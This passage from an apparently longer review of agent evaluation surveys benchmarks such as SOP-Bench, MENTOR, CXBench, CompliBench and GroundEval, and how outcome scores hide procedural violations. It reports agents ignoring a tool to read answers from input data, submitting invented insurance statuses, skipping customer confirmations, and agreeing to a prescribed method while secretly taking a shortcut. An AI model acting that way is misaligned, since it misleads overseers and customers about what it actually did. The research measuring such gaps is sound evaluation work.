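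An agent that trusts the tool can therefore score at most 88 out of 150, or 58.7%. In the preliminary tests, DeepSeek scored 45% with stepwise delivery, and the records showed that it had followed the procedure in every trial. With the whole SOP, it scored higher, at 57%, because it broke the procedure by disregarding the tool and reading the correct barcode result directly from the task's input data.

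In the original results, the best combination scored 69% on this procedure, using a larger set of 200 tasks. If the defect was equally common in that set, some of those successes probably also came from agents that disregarded the tool.

### A registration that cannot fail

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of defect in the patient intake procedure. The agent looks up whether the patient's insurance and other details are valid, then passes the results to `registerPatient`. A real registration system would reject a patient whose insurance was invalid. The benchmark's version ignores the arguments and returns the stored correct result for that patient, and the scorer doesn't read the arguments either.

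The agent can therefore look up the insurance, ignore the answer, register the patient with an invented status and still pass. Anand and colleagues ran 35 patient intake tasks five times with several open-weight models. In 68% of Qwen3's successful runs and 48% of Llama 3.1's, the agent called the registration tool with inputs that didn't match the lookup results. When the researchers added software that blocks such calls, no successful run contained one.

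Grounded success would not detect these runs, because the agent may well have called all six tools. GLM's grounded success on patient intake rose from 48% to 100% with stepwise delivery, but that figure doesn't show whether GLM passed on what it had looked up. Neither do the perfect scores that several models achieved on this procedure in the original results.

The barcode tool lowers the scores of agents that follow the procedure, and the registration tool raises the scores of some that don't. Such errors don't simply cancel out across a benchmark, because they affect different procedures and may affect some models more than others.

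### Tasks that an agent cannot guess

A test designer can also write tasks that a model is unlikely to get right by guessing. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) does this with 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a particular tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, so a model that answers from memory will almost certainly be wrong. The other 250 tasks need no tool and are included to identify models that call one every time.

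A rule-based classifier and two LLM judges vote on whether, in each run, the model skipped the tool, ignored the result, added invented details or used the tool cleanly. Grok 4.3 did best of the 19 models, with 86.3% clean use. Skipping is common even with a prompt that specifies when to call a tool. Grok 4.3 skipped the tool in 11.8% of the tasks that needed one, and the other models skipped it in 12% to 29%.

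The results also show what a measure based on tool names can miss:

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Clean use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 47.3% |

The two models called tools about equally often, so they would score nearly the same on a count of calls. But Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in almost a third of the tasks. It also called a tool in 98% of the tasks that didn't need one, so its calls are weak evidence of whether it understood the task.

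Two other small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls at all. Some of their answers nevertheless cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. (For Mistral-7B, the software that reads the model's output may be partly to blame.)

Soni's tasks take a single turn and involve no chain of steps, so the skip rates don't apply directly to SOPs, but the same design could be used to test them. For example, half the businesses in a verification test could look sound on paper but have a sanctioned owner whom only the lookup would reveal. An agent that skipped the lookup would then often fail.

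### A skipped confirmation in payments

In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) looked for skipped steps in a payment system in which several agents pass control to one another. They tested 18 models in 90,000 runs, including 1,250 payment runs per model. The correct path for a payment has 10 handoffs, one of which returns control to an agent that asks the customer to confirm.

Their measure compares the handoffs in a run with the expected ones. Recall is the share of expected handoffs that occurred, precision is the share of actual handoffs that were expected, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two:

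score = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

When a customer made a direct request, such as "Process my payment", some models skipped the confirmation, but the payment still went through correctly. These runs made 8 of the 10 expected handoffs and no others, so recall was 0.8, precision was 1 and the score was 88.9%.

Ten of the 18 models skipped the confirmation at least once, and four of the ten had a perfect task success rate. Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic, but it was extremely rare for these four. Each skip lowers a run's score by 11.1 points, so GPT-4.1's average of 99.96% implies that it skipped the confirmation for four or five of its 1,250 payments. The same calculation gives about three skips each for Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B, and one for Qwen2.5 32B. The other eight models, including GPT-5.2, never skipped it.

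For capable models in this system, a correct payment was very good evidence that the agents had followed the path. The researchers had already used their measure to improve the prompts and add fixed routing rules, so the shortcut may have been more common before. The remaining rate could still matter to a payment company, because at GPT-4.1's rate several thousand payments in a million would be unconfirmed. By contrast, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27% to 78% of successes on τ-bench concealed a violation, but its figures come from an LLM judge and include faults in what the agents said.

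### What lists of required tools would settle

Schabert and Peters call for annotating each task in Amazon's SOP-Bench with the tools it requires. The list might contain only the registration lookup and the escalation for a company that fails its registration check, but all the checks for a company that passes. It would also need to allow for any alternatives the SOP permits.

With such lists, researchers could require full coverage without penalizing an agent that was right to stop early. They could check whether GLM and Kimi really missed more necessary steps with stepwise delivery, and whether the loss on video classification is real. They could also count the correct answers reached by following the complete procedure, which might be considerably fewer than those reached by following half of it.

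The work is substantial but feasible. UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench already derives the required checks for each task from machine-readable rules. Amazon's SOP-Bench has reference answers detailed enough to work out the required tools for only 2 of its 12 procedures. Experts would have to annotate the other 10 or write their rules in code.

A verifier that checks only tool names would still pass the patient intake runs with invented inputs. To catch those, it also needs a specification of which earlier result each argument should come from, so that it can compare the insurance status the agent looked up with the one it submitted.

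## Does a correct result show that the conversation was compliant?

An agent can make every required tool call, file the right record and still leave out what it had to tell the customer, as Run C did in the bank dispute. A company could score the records and read only a few conversations if such runs were rare. To measure how common they are in regulated work, Yu and colleagues used CXBench to test seven models on 120 tasks, 20 each from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Most runs with a correct result broke at least one of the benchmark's process requirements.

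### From a regulation to a verdict

Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts by hand and merged the duplicates into 53 rule cards. Each card cites a provision and specifies when it applies, what the agent must do, what evidence the trace should contain and how to check it. Language models then wrote tasks based on the cards. Software engineers reviewed the checks and industry collaborators reviewed the rules. Yu and colleagues don't regard these reviews as legal validation, so a failed check doesn't prove that an agent broke the law.

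In the paper's opening case, two agents file identical bank disputes, but only one gives the written-confirmation notice. A published task file with the same requirement shows how the benchmark distinguishes such runs. In this task, the customer reports that a cash machine paid out 60 dollars but the bank debited 100. The agent can look up the session, classify the error, draft a dispute and record that it has given a notice. The software files the draft only after the simulated customer confirms the transaction number, merchant, amount and reason.

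Suppose two agents both get this far, but the second never mentions written confirmation. Both pass when a program compares their filed disputes with the customer's facts. Both also have the draft, confirmation and filing in the right order, with matching details. The second agent passes on outcome but fails on process, solely because it didn't mention written confirmation.

### How many correct results were false-passes

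A run passes on process only if it passes both the rule-based verifier and the LLM judge. A false-pass is then:

false-pass = correct outcome and failed process

Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.29%) had a correct outcome, and 116 (13.81%) passed on both outcome and process. The other 466 runs with a correct outcome were false-passes, because their conversations were not compliant. False-passes make up 55.48% of all runs and 80.07% of the runs with a correct outcome.

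The table shows the number of runs out of 120 for each model:

| Model | Correct outcome | Passed both | False-pass | False-passes among correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 93 | 26 | 67 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 25 | 52 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 74 | 18 | 56 | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85 | 18 | 67 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 16 | 77 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 85 | 10 | 75 | 88% |
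| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 3 | 72 | 96% |

On outcomes alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tied with GLM-5.1, and GPT-5.4 ranked fifth. When process was also counted, GPT-5.4 was one run behind GLM-5.1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked fifth. GPT-4o-mini had about as many correct outcomes as GPT-5.4-mini, but it passed both the outcome and process checks only three times.

The exact order of the models is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of passing both checks is about 15% to 29% for GPT-5.4 and 8% to 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yu and colleagues found significant differences in only 6 of the 21 pairs of models.

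### Missing words or misplaced steps?

False-passes are much more common in some domains than in others. Each domain has 140 runs:

| Domain | Correct outcome | Passed both | False-passes among correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 132 | 8 | 94% |
| Government benefits | 118 | 6 | 95% |
| Healthcare | 19 | 3 | 84% |
| Insurance | 113 | 25 | 78% |
| Utilities | 106 | 37 | 65% |
| Telecommunications | 94 | 37 | 61% |

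Banking and government benefits have the most correct outcomes, but they account for half of all false passes. Agents there nearly always produced the right record but very rarely met all the process requirements. In healthcare, they rarely produced the right record.

The verifier has 53 programmed rules, of which 35 failed at least once. There also happen to be 53 rule cards, but some of the programmed rules only enforce the benchmark's own filing steps. Yu and colleagues single out an insurance rule that requires the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting the claim has authority to do so. This rule failed in 47 false-passes, more than half of the insurance total. It comes from an institution's workflow, and the cited regulations don't prescribe that order.

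No single programmed rule accounts for much of the overall result. Yu and colleagues removed the rules that runs had broken, one at a time, and regraded the runs. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, the largest change came from removing the insurance rule, which raised the number of Qwen3.6-Plus runs that passed both checks from 18 to 24. Most runs that broke one rule also failed in some other way.

The LLM judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, the programmed rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. Of the 582 runs with a correct outcome, a grader with only the programmed rules would therefore have passed 445, and one with only the judge would have passed 154.

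The counts show only which grader caught each failure, so they don't establish that about 70% of the failures were in the messages. The judge also reads the tool calls, and some programmed rules concern the timing of disclosures. In one insurance run, GPT-5.4-mini filed the right request for a total-loss review, but the verifier found that it had never checked the reporter's authority. The judge found that it hadn't looked up the existing claim before a later check, which is a fault in the tool calls. The judge also faulted the agent for including the required notices with the first draft but not with the corrected one.

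Cao and colleagues separate words from actions more clearly in their study of τ-bench. Their judge compares what the agent did with the policy, what it told the customer with the policy and the retrieved data, and what it claimed to have done with its actual tool calls. The table shows how the violations divide up in airline runs that τ-bench had counted as successes:

| Type of violation | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
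|---|---|---|---|
| Action against the policy | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| False statement about the policy | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| False statement about retrieved data | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Claimed and actual actions differ | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Customer's wishes or questions neglected | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

For all three models, actions that broke the policy make up at most about a third of the violations. Many of the other violations could matter to a customer. For instance, Mistral Large 3 made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. After the customer confirmed, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to act but didn't make the tool call.

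### When the agent can file by itself

Yu and colleagues also scored GPT-5.4 in a mode that gives the agent the filing tools, which CXBench's default mode reserves for the software. The number of runs that passed both checks fell from 25 to 1, while the number with a correct outcome rose from 77 to 81.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that an agent with more authority neglects the procedure. The grader still applied a rule against the agent filing anything itself, even though this mode relies on the agent to file. Without that rule, 9 runs pass. Yu and colleagues then also removed the checks that the customer had confirmed the draft and that the filed details matched it, along with the judge's corresponding criteria. With these changes, 22 runs passed, and the remaining difference from 25 could easily be chance.

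The comparison between 22 and 25 no longer tests whether the agent asked for consent. In some of the 13 runs that make up the difference between 9 and 22, the agent may have filed without consent. In others, the software may not have logged the confirmation in the form the rule requires.

Yu and colleagues state that both modes use the same 120 recorded traces and that they did not rerun the agent or the simulated customer. This is a more basic problem, because it is hard to reconcile with the change in outcomes or with giving the agent new tools. If they only rescored old runs, the experiment shows how much the scores depend on the grading rules, not how GPT-5.4 behaves when it can file by itself.

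### Minor faults and unstated rules

The judge fails a run for even a minor fault, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many false-passes involved only minor ones.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) extracted rules from the agent's prompt and used an LLM judge to check runs of τ²-bench against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect result in 58 runs, and 48 of these (83%) contained at least one violation, which is close to CXBench's 80%. But the most frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The prompt forbids this, though the customer would hardly notice it. It occurred in 128 of the model's 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 48 runs must include it.

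The same runs may contain more serious violations. Sharma and colleagues also found that o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which a bank would care about far more than the format of a message. A company can't judge how worried to be from a percentage that counts both equally. The researchers warn that developers who receive an alert for every stylistic slip will soon ignore the alerts.

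CXBench's agents may also have broken some rules because they didn't know them. The agent gets policy instructions but not the full grading specification, and Yu and colleagues don't report how much of the specification the instructions cover. In the cash-machine task file, the private facts include the address and the bank's requirement for written confirmation. The agent can't see these facts directly, so it can give a correct notice only if its instructions or a tool provide them.

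τ-bench avoids most of this problem because the agent has the policy in its prompt. Cao and colleagues still found that about 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a violation, as did 76% of Mistral Large 3's in retail and 78% in the airline domain. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain the whole gap between results and compliance. But GPT-5's rate is only about a third of CXBench's 80%, and it too treats every violation as disqualifying. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much CXBench's rate would fall if its agents knew every rule.

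### The judge, the expert and the single run

GPT-5.6 Sol grades CXBench's semantic checks. To test how much the results depend on the choice of grader, Yu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra regrade 720 runs, leaving out those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of runs that passed both checks rose only from 13.89% to 14.72%, and no model overtook one that had originally scored higher. GLM-5.1 changed the most, rising from 26 passes to 34.

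The two judges agreed on 92.22% of the process verdicts. This figure overstates how closely their judgments match, because most runs fail under either judge and breaking a programmed rule fails a run whatever the judge decides. Both judges are also OpenAI models and used the same evaluation protocol, so a mistake in a checklist could mislead both.

The comparison with a human is more informative. One software-engineering expert graded 120 runs by GPT-5.4-mini:

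| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 23 | 4 |
| Expert failed | 10 | 83 |

The judge agreed with the expert on 106 runs (88.33%). It was slightly more lenient, failing 87 runs where the expert failed 93. The expert confirmed 83 of those 87 failures. At that error rate, the judge would have wrongly failed about 20 of the 428 false-passes it failed overall. Even if none of those 20 had broken a programmed rule, false-passes would still make up about 77% of the correct outcomes.

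This is reassuring about how the judge applies the criteria, but Yu and colleagues used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so agreement on new runs could be lower. All the runs came from one agent model, and only one expert labeled them, so we don't know whether a second expert would have agreed. The comparison also doesn't test whether the criteria interpret the regulations fairly.

Cao and colleagues checked their judge by reading all 131 airline successes in which it had found a violation. They confirmed the violation in 93.8% to 95.2% of these, depending on the model. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. The check covers only flagged runs, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

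CXBench keeps one run for each model and task. Yu and colleagues repeated runs only after network failures, so they didn't select the better attempts. With 840 runs, chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, but one run per task isn't enough to tell whether a model complies consistently. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times. In retail, GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts in 58% of the tasks, but did so without a violation in 24%. Counting violations also changed the ranking of models. In retail, Mistral Large 3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% against 61%), but a lower rate of success without a violation (16% against 27%).

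### Promises that the log contradicts

Scoring the messages instead of the result has its own weakness, because an agent can describe a procedure that it didn't follow. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested this with instructions about method, such as reading 50 files one at a time. A batch tool offered a shortcut. The measure is the difference between two rates:

compliance gap = share of runs that promise to follow the method − share that follow it

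In all ten runs of the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method but used the shortcut each time. None of the six main models complied in any of their 60 default runs.

The default condition is hard to interpret because Shin describes its wording only as "check these files", so it is unclear how explicitly the prompt ruled out the shortcut. When the instruction included "do NOT batch read", compliance (the share of files the agent read individually) reached 90% to 100% for four models, but was 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for GPT-4o. Clear instructions thus fixed much of the problem, though not for every model. Correcting the agent partway through the task also worked in all 30 default runs in which Shin tried it.

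The effect also depends on the task. Average compliance was 97% when the procedure required a written reason for each decision, but compliance was only 4% when the agent had to find and mask personal data before analyzing a document, even though that task had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Written reasons appear in the agent's output, while a skipped masking step may leave no sign in the final answer.

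Shin attributes the gap to training that rewards an agent's text without checking its actions, so two runs with the same text get the same reward even if only one follows the procedure. This explains why training might fail to favor compliance. To explain why agents tend to take the shortcut, Shin also has to assume that training pushes them toward the action that takes less effort. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out others, such as unclear instructions. The models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

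Shin also asked nine people to judge compliance from the text alone. They read the output from 29 runs, 15 of them compliant, and sorted the runs into genuine, partial and false compliance. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15. Guessing would probably have got a few right, which suggests they were too suspicious as well as short of information. Six language models did better on the same runs, averaging 40% to 53% correct, with a best score of 60%.

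A mathematical argument in the paper concerns the limits of such judgments. By a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, no amount of analysis can extract information that a text doesn't contain. If two runs have exactly the same messages, no reader can tell which agent opened the files. But whether messages usually contain clues about the agent's actions is an empirical matter, and the language models' scores suggest that some do. (Shin also states that no earlier benchmark measured whether agents follow a prescribed process, which overlooks UC Santa Barbara's SOPBench.)

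The false identity check in Run D is the same kind of claim in customer service.

### Good dialogue with poor results

A pleasant and coherent conversation is also weak evidence that the customer got what they wanted. SAGE found agents that stayed polite while choosing wrong actions, and *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) found a similar mismatch across a much wider range of tools. Each of its 2,620 problems begins with a vague request, such as a question about when the next big game is. The agent has to ask which sport and team the user means, look up the answer and then handle two follow-up questions.

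An LLM judge decides whether the agent fully met each of the three requests. The same model rates the whole dialogue from 0 to 1. Correctness counts for 30% of the rating, adaptability for 10%, and consistency, relevance and efficiency for 20% each.

| Model | Dialogue quality | Requests met | All three met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.817 | 56.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.809 | 69.6% | 39.8% |
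| Gemma 4 31B | 0.759 | 67.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.740 | 64.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.709 | 61.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.693 | 55.2% | 24.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.685 | 67.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.683 | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.646 | 57.0% | 25.1% |

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between dialogue quality and success rate is only 0.23, though nine models are too few to estimate it precisely. GPT-5.4-mini has the best dialogue quality and the second-worst success rate, while GLM-5.2 is seventh on quality and second on success. In one dialogue, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but met none of the three requests.

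Efficiency explains part of this. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls, 3.6 per dialogue, and had by far the best efficiency rating. An agent that makes a few sensible calls and then politely gives up can score well on most of the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on success and a close second on quality, so a model can do well on both.

Gholami and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators and found better agreement on success (a kappa of 0.68) than on dialogue quality (0.53). Both measures still have problems because the judge, GPT-OSS 120B, is also one of the agents, and it grades follow-ups without the tool results from earlier requests. It may therefore reject an answer that correctly reuses those results.

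The rubric doesn't measure compliance, because no written procedure tells the agent what to disclose or when to ask for consent. ToolTurns therefore shows that a company can't infer success from general dialogue quality, but it doesn't show whether a compliant conversation is evidence of a correct result.

### What each record adds

In CXBench, GPT-5.4 passed on process in 26 of its 120 default runs, and 25 of those also had a correct outcome. A process pass was therefore strong evidence of a correct result for this model, but only 25 of its 77 correct results came with a process pass. The process checks include steps such as confirming and filing the right draft, so an agent that fails to complete the task will usually fail them too. Passing a checklist that covered only disclosures and tone would be much weaker evidence of a correct result.

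The outcome check is worth keeping even where it rarely changes the overall verdict. In the cash-machine dispute, a grader can tell from the messages that the agent explained written confirmation and that the customer agreed to the draft. But the grader needs the filed record to check that the bank's system then stored the right transaction number.

Run D requires checking the messages against the tool log. If a company keeps its call recordings and system logs separately, someone has to match them up first.

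## Can conversational compliance be graded reliably?

CXBench's finding that correct results often came with non-compliant conversations rests largely on an LLM judge's verdicts, and some researchers prefer not to use LLM judges. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because comparing databases provides "unambiguous success criteria". Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that LLM judges reward plausible prose and have known biases, such as favoring longer answers. On this view, the final score reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

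Researchers who grade conversations can reply that a rough measure of compliance is better than an exact measure of part of it. Database comparisons avoid errors in grading disclosures only because they don't check whether the agent made them.

### Exact scores from faulty answer keys

A grading program makes mistakes when its answer key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found that some reference answers broke the benchmark's own policy, for example by exchanging a product for the identical product. The customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might have to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the program accepts only one of them.

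Correcting the airline tasks changed the models' ranking. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original tasks, behind Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%) and Qwen3-Thinking (49.3%). It came first on the corrected tasks with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (72.1%) and Qwen3-Thinking (58.5%). The revision changed both answers and instructions, so these gains don't measure the effect of wrong answers alone.

Some of the corrections are open to dispute. The airline policy allows compensation for a delayed flight after "changing or cancelling" the reservation. Cuadron and colleagues count it as an error when a reference answer compensates a customer who keeps the reservation. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) considers both readings of the clause defensible. Cao found such ambiguities in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% at the rest. τ³-bench later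 revised all seven tasks without changing the policy. It assigned opposite answers to two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule.

A program can also misread the log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that a program for labeling violations in τ-bench runs paired some completed actions with unrelated results, because most of the runs reuse the identifiers that link a tool call to its result.

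### How CompliBench tests a judge

Yang and colleagues published CompliBench in April 2026 to measure how often LLM judges are wrong. Measuring that requires conversations with known violations, so they planted violations in them.

The original guidelines came from real companies, and a language model expanded them into a larger pool. For each workflow or condition rule, a model then wrote altered versions that contradict the original in a way that is visible in the text, such as making the agent collect different information. Two LLM judges screened each altered version. One checked whether the agent's reply had changed in substance, and the other checked whether the reply violated the original rule. A version passed only if the first judge detected a change and the second missed the violation.

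To generate each conversation, the software altered 30% of the workflow rules and, half the time, one condition rule. The agent followed the resulting document while a simulated customer steered the conversation toward the altered rules. The software recorded which rule governed each reply, so it could label every turn automatically. The benchmark has 318 conversations covering airlines, healthcare and insurance, averaging 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each.

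The judge under test reads the conversation and the original guidelines. For each agent turn, it names the rule that governs the turn and then decides whether the turn breaks it. The table shows simple averages over the three domains:

| Judge | Compliant turns: right rule and no violation found | Violating turns flagged | Conversations with every turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 93.6% | 52.5% |
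| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 88.3% | 87.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 90.2% | 83.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 87.3% | 84.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 80.9% | 35.2% |
| GLM-5 | 83.4% | 88.8% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7% | 87.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87.7% | 74.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.1% | 89.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 54.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 47.5% | 28.7% | 1.6% |

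The last column is a harsh standard, because one misnamed rule in 17 turns fails a conversation. A company usually cares more about whether the judge catches violations and how often it raises false alarms. The table shows how often the judge catches violations but not its false alarm rate, because the score for compliant turns also counts a correct "no violation" verdict as wrong if the judge named the wrong rule.

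### Too strict and too lenient

Yang and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's errors by hand and found that 119 of the 208 errors on compliant turns (57%) came from matching the turn to the wrong rule. In the published example, GPT-5 matched a polite goodbye to the rule about transferring callers but correctly judged that there was no violation. If that example is typical, GPT-5 wrongly flagged only about 3% of compliant turns.

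Most of the other errors on compliant turns came from grading too strictly. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a policy "effective today", and the agent recorded that day's date, as the rule required. GPT-5 marked this as a violation on the grounds that the date was arbitrary.

GPT-5 was too lenient on violating turns. It missed 256 violations, 180 of them (70%) because of wrong matches, typically where the faulty reply resembled a different workflow step. In another 41, it accepted something similar to the required action. For example, one rule required the agent to transfer a customer with a damaged wheelchair to a human agent or a claims workflow. The agent recorded the claim itself, and GPT-5 accepted this.

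Reasonable auditors might agree with GPT-5 in some of these cases. In one, a customer asked the agent to email some documents. The rule required the agent to ask whether the customer preferred email or SMS, but the agent asked only for the address. GPT-5 marked a violation, while the answer key counts the turn as compliant because the customer had already chosen email. The turn would also be a violation under INSURE-Dial's procedural standard, which requires the agent to ask.

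The scores probably understate how well judges catch ordinary violations in real calls, because Yang and colleagues kept only violations that a judge had missed. This selection may also have introduced errors into the answer key, because the screening judge may sometimes have been right to find no violation in a reply that the benchmark labels as one. A human expert agreed with that judge on 84 of 100 sampled variants, but Yang and colleagues don't report the figure for just the variants they kept.

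### A small judge with special training

The trained judge in the table is Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,400 airline examples with explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the correct labels. Training raised the share of conversations the judge graded entirely correctly from under 2% to 45.5%. The trained judge beat GPT-5 on airline conversations and in healthcare and insurance, the two domains it had not trained on. It beat Gemini 3 Pro only on airline conversations.

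A company could run a fairly good judge cheaply. But the training and test conversations came from the same pipeline, so the model may have partly learned how that pipeline plants violations. Testing it on real calls would show how much of its skill carries over. The general-purpose judges date from early 2026 or earlier, and current models may do better.

### How judge errors distort a compliance rate

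Suppose a judge checks 1,000 conversations for one requirement, such as the written-confirmation notice in the bank dispute. It catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant conversations. If v is the true violation rate, then:

measured violation rate = 0.90 × v + 0.05 × (1 − v)

| True violations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Measured violation rate | Flags that are correct |
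|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 2 | 49 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 400 (40%) | 360 | 40 | 30 | 39.0% | 92% |
| 800 (80%) | 720 | 80 | 10 | 73.0% | 99% |

When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, and an agent that complies 98% of the time appears to comply only 93.3% of the time. At a 40% violation rate, misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so the measured compliance rate is close to the true one even though 70 verdicts are wrong. At an 80% violation rate, misses outnumber false alarms and the agent looks more compliant than it is. A judge with these error rates could not produce a finding like CXBench's from agents that mostly complied, but it would be a poor monitor for an agent that rarely breaks the rules.

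Grading errors also obscure differences between good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 4% would have a measured rate of 8.4%. That is only a quarter higher than the measured rate for the 2% agent, even though it breaks the rule twice as often.

A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

v = (measured rate − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)

For a measured rate of 6.7%, this correction gives a violation rate of 2%. If the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the corrected rate is 3.1%, and if it is 6%, the corrected rate is 0.8%. The correction is therefore useful for rare violations only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely.

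Longer conversations make false alarms more likely. If GPT-5 wrongly flags an estimated 3% of compliant turns and its errors are independent, about 40% of fully compliant 17-turn conversations would contain at least one false alarm.

### Ways to rely less on judges

Designers can hand some of the judge's work to programs, or combine several judges. Each method covers different obligations:

| Method | Can check | Cannot check |
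|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of logged events | Identity check before account access, logged consent before filing | What a notice said, whether the customer understood it, any step that the software didn't log |
| Approved replies | Required and forbidden sentences, and when the agent used them | Agents that write their own replies, whether the agent understood the customer |
| Vote among judges | Any obligation visible in the messages, including wording and tone | Rules that most of the judges misread, claims that only the tool log can refute |
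| GroundEval | Whether the agent consulted the right records and had permission to do so | Spoken disclosures, questions, consent, tone |

CXBench uses the first method for customer confirmation, and the Thai debt-collection agent uses the second. When the software doesn't log a step, a judge can find the turn that contains the notice and a program can check that the notice came before the filing, which leaves the judge a much narrower question.

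Judges seem to grade more reliably when the questions are narrow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, judges agreed closely with three annotators on specific checks, such as whether an agent had read a file, but struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions across a long log. In CompliBench's pipeline, LLM judges that were told which rule applied to each turn agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 turns, though the turns were not chosen to be difficult.

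The wording of the question can matter as much as its scope. *Write Once, Check Many* tested a judge on a rule against canceling retail orders. When the rule was worded simply, the judge's AUC was 0.75. AUC is the chance that the judge gives a violating run a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the same rule was paraphrased, the judge gave all 152 runs the same score, and its AUC fell to 0.5.

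SAGE uses a majority vote of three judges, which helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge independently misses 20% of violations, the majority misses about 10%, and a false-alarm rate of 5% falls to 0.7%. But judges are likely to share many errors. Rules that look alike, the main source of GPT-5's mistakes, would probably confuse other models too.

### What GroundEval checks

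GroundEval does not use a judge. It tests agents that answer questions from company records. A machine-readable contract specifies what the agent must check, which records it may use and which dates apply. The software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. A program then scores the agent's structured answer and the path it took through the records.

There are three kinds of question. *Silence* questions test whether the agent looked in the right places before stating that something never happened. *Perspective* questions ask whether a certain employee could have known a fact at a certain time. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one logged event led to another. The combined score is:

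score = (answer weight × answer score + path weight × path score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke limits on access or dates. At a rate of 50%, the agent loses three quarters of its score.

In Flynt's main example, the agent said that no wiki page involving a colleague named Jamie had been created on a certain day. Such a page existed, but the agent never opened it. Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, rated the response 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273. For silence questions, it weights the answer at 0.3 and the path at 0.7, so the combined score was 0.191.

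This is a weak argument against judges in general. The two judges saw only the question and the agent's prose, so they couldn't know which pages the agent had opened. The answer was also wrong, and a simple answer key would have caught it. Flynt doesn't test judges that can read the log, or compare GroundEval's verdicts with human auditors'. A contract that omits a necessary check will make the score wrong every time, as a faulty answer key would.

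In customer service, a contract could require a successful identity check and so catch the false claim in Run D. A contract could also catch an agent that tells a customer "we have no earlier dispute from you" without searching for one. But it would not detect the missing notice in Run C, because the agent doesn't need to fetch a record to read out a notice.

### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

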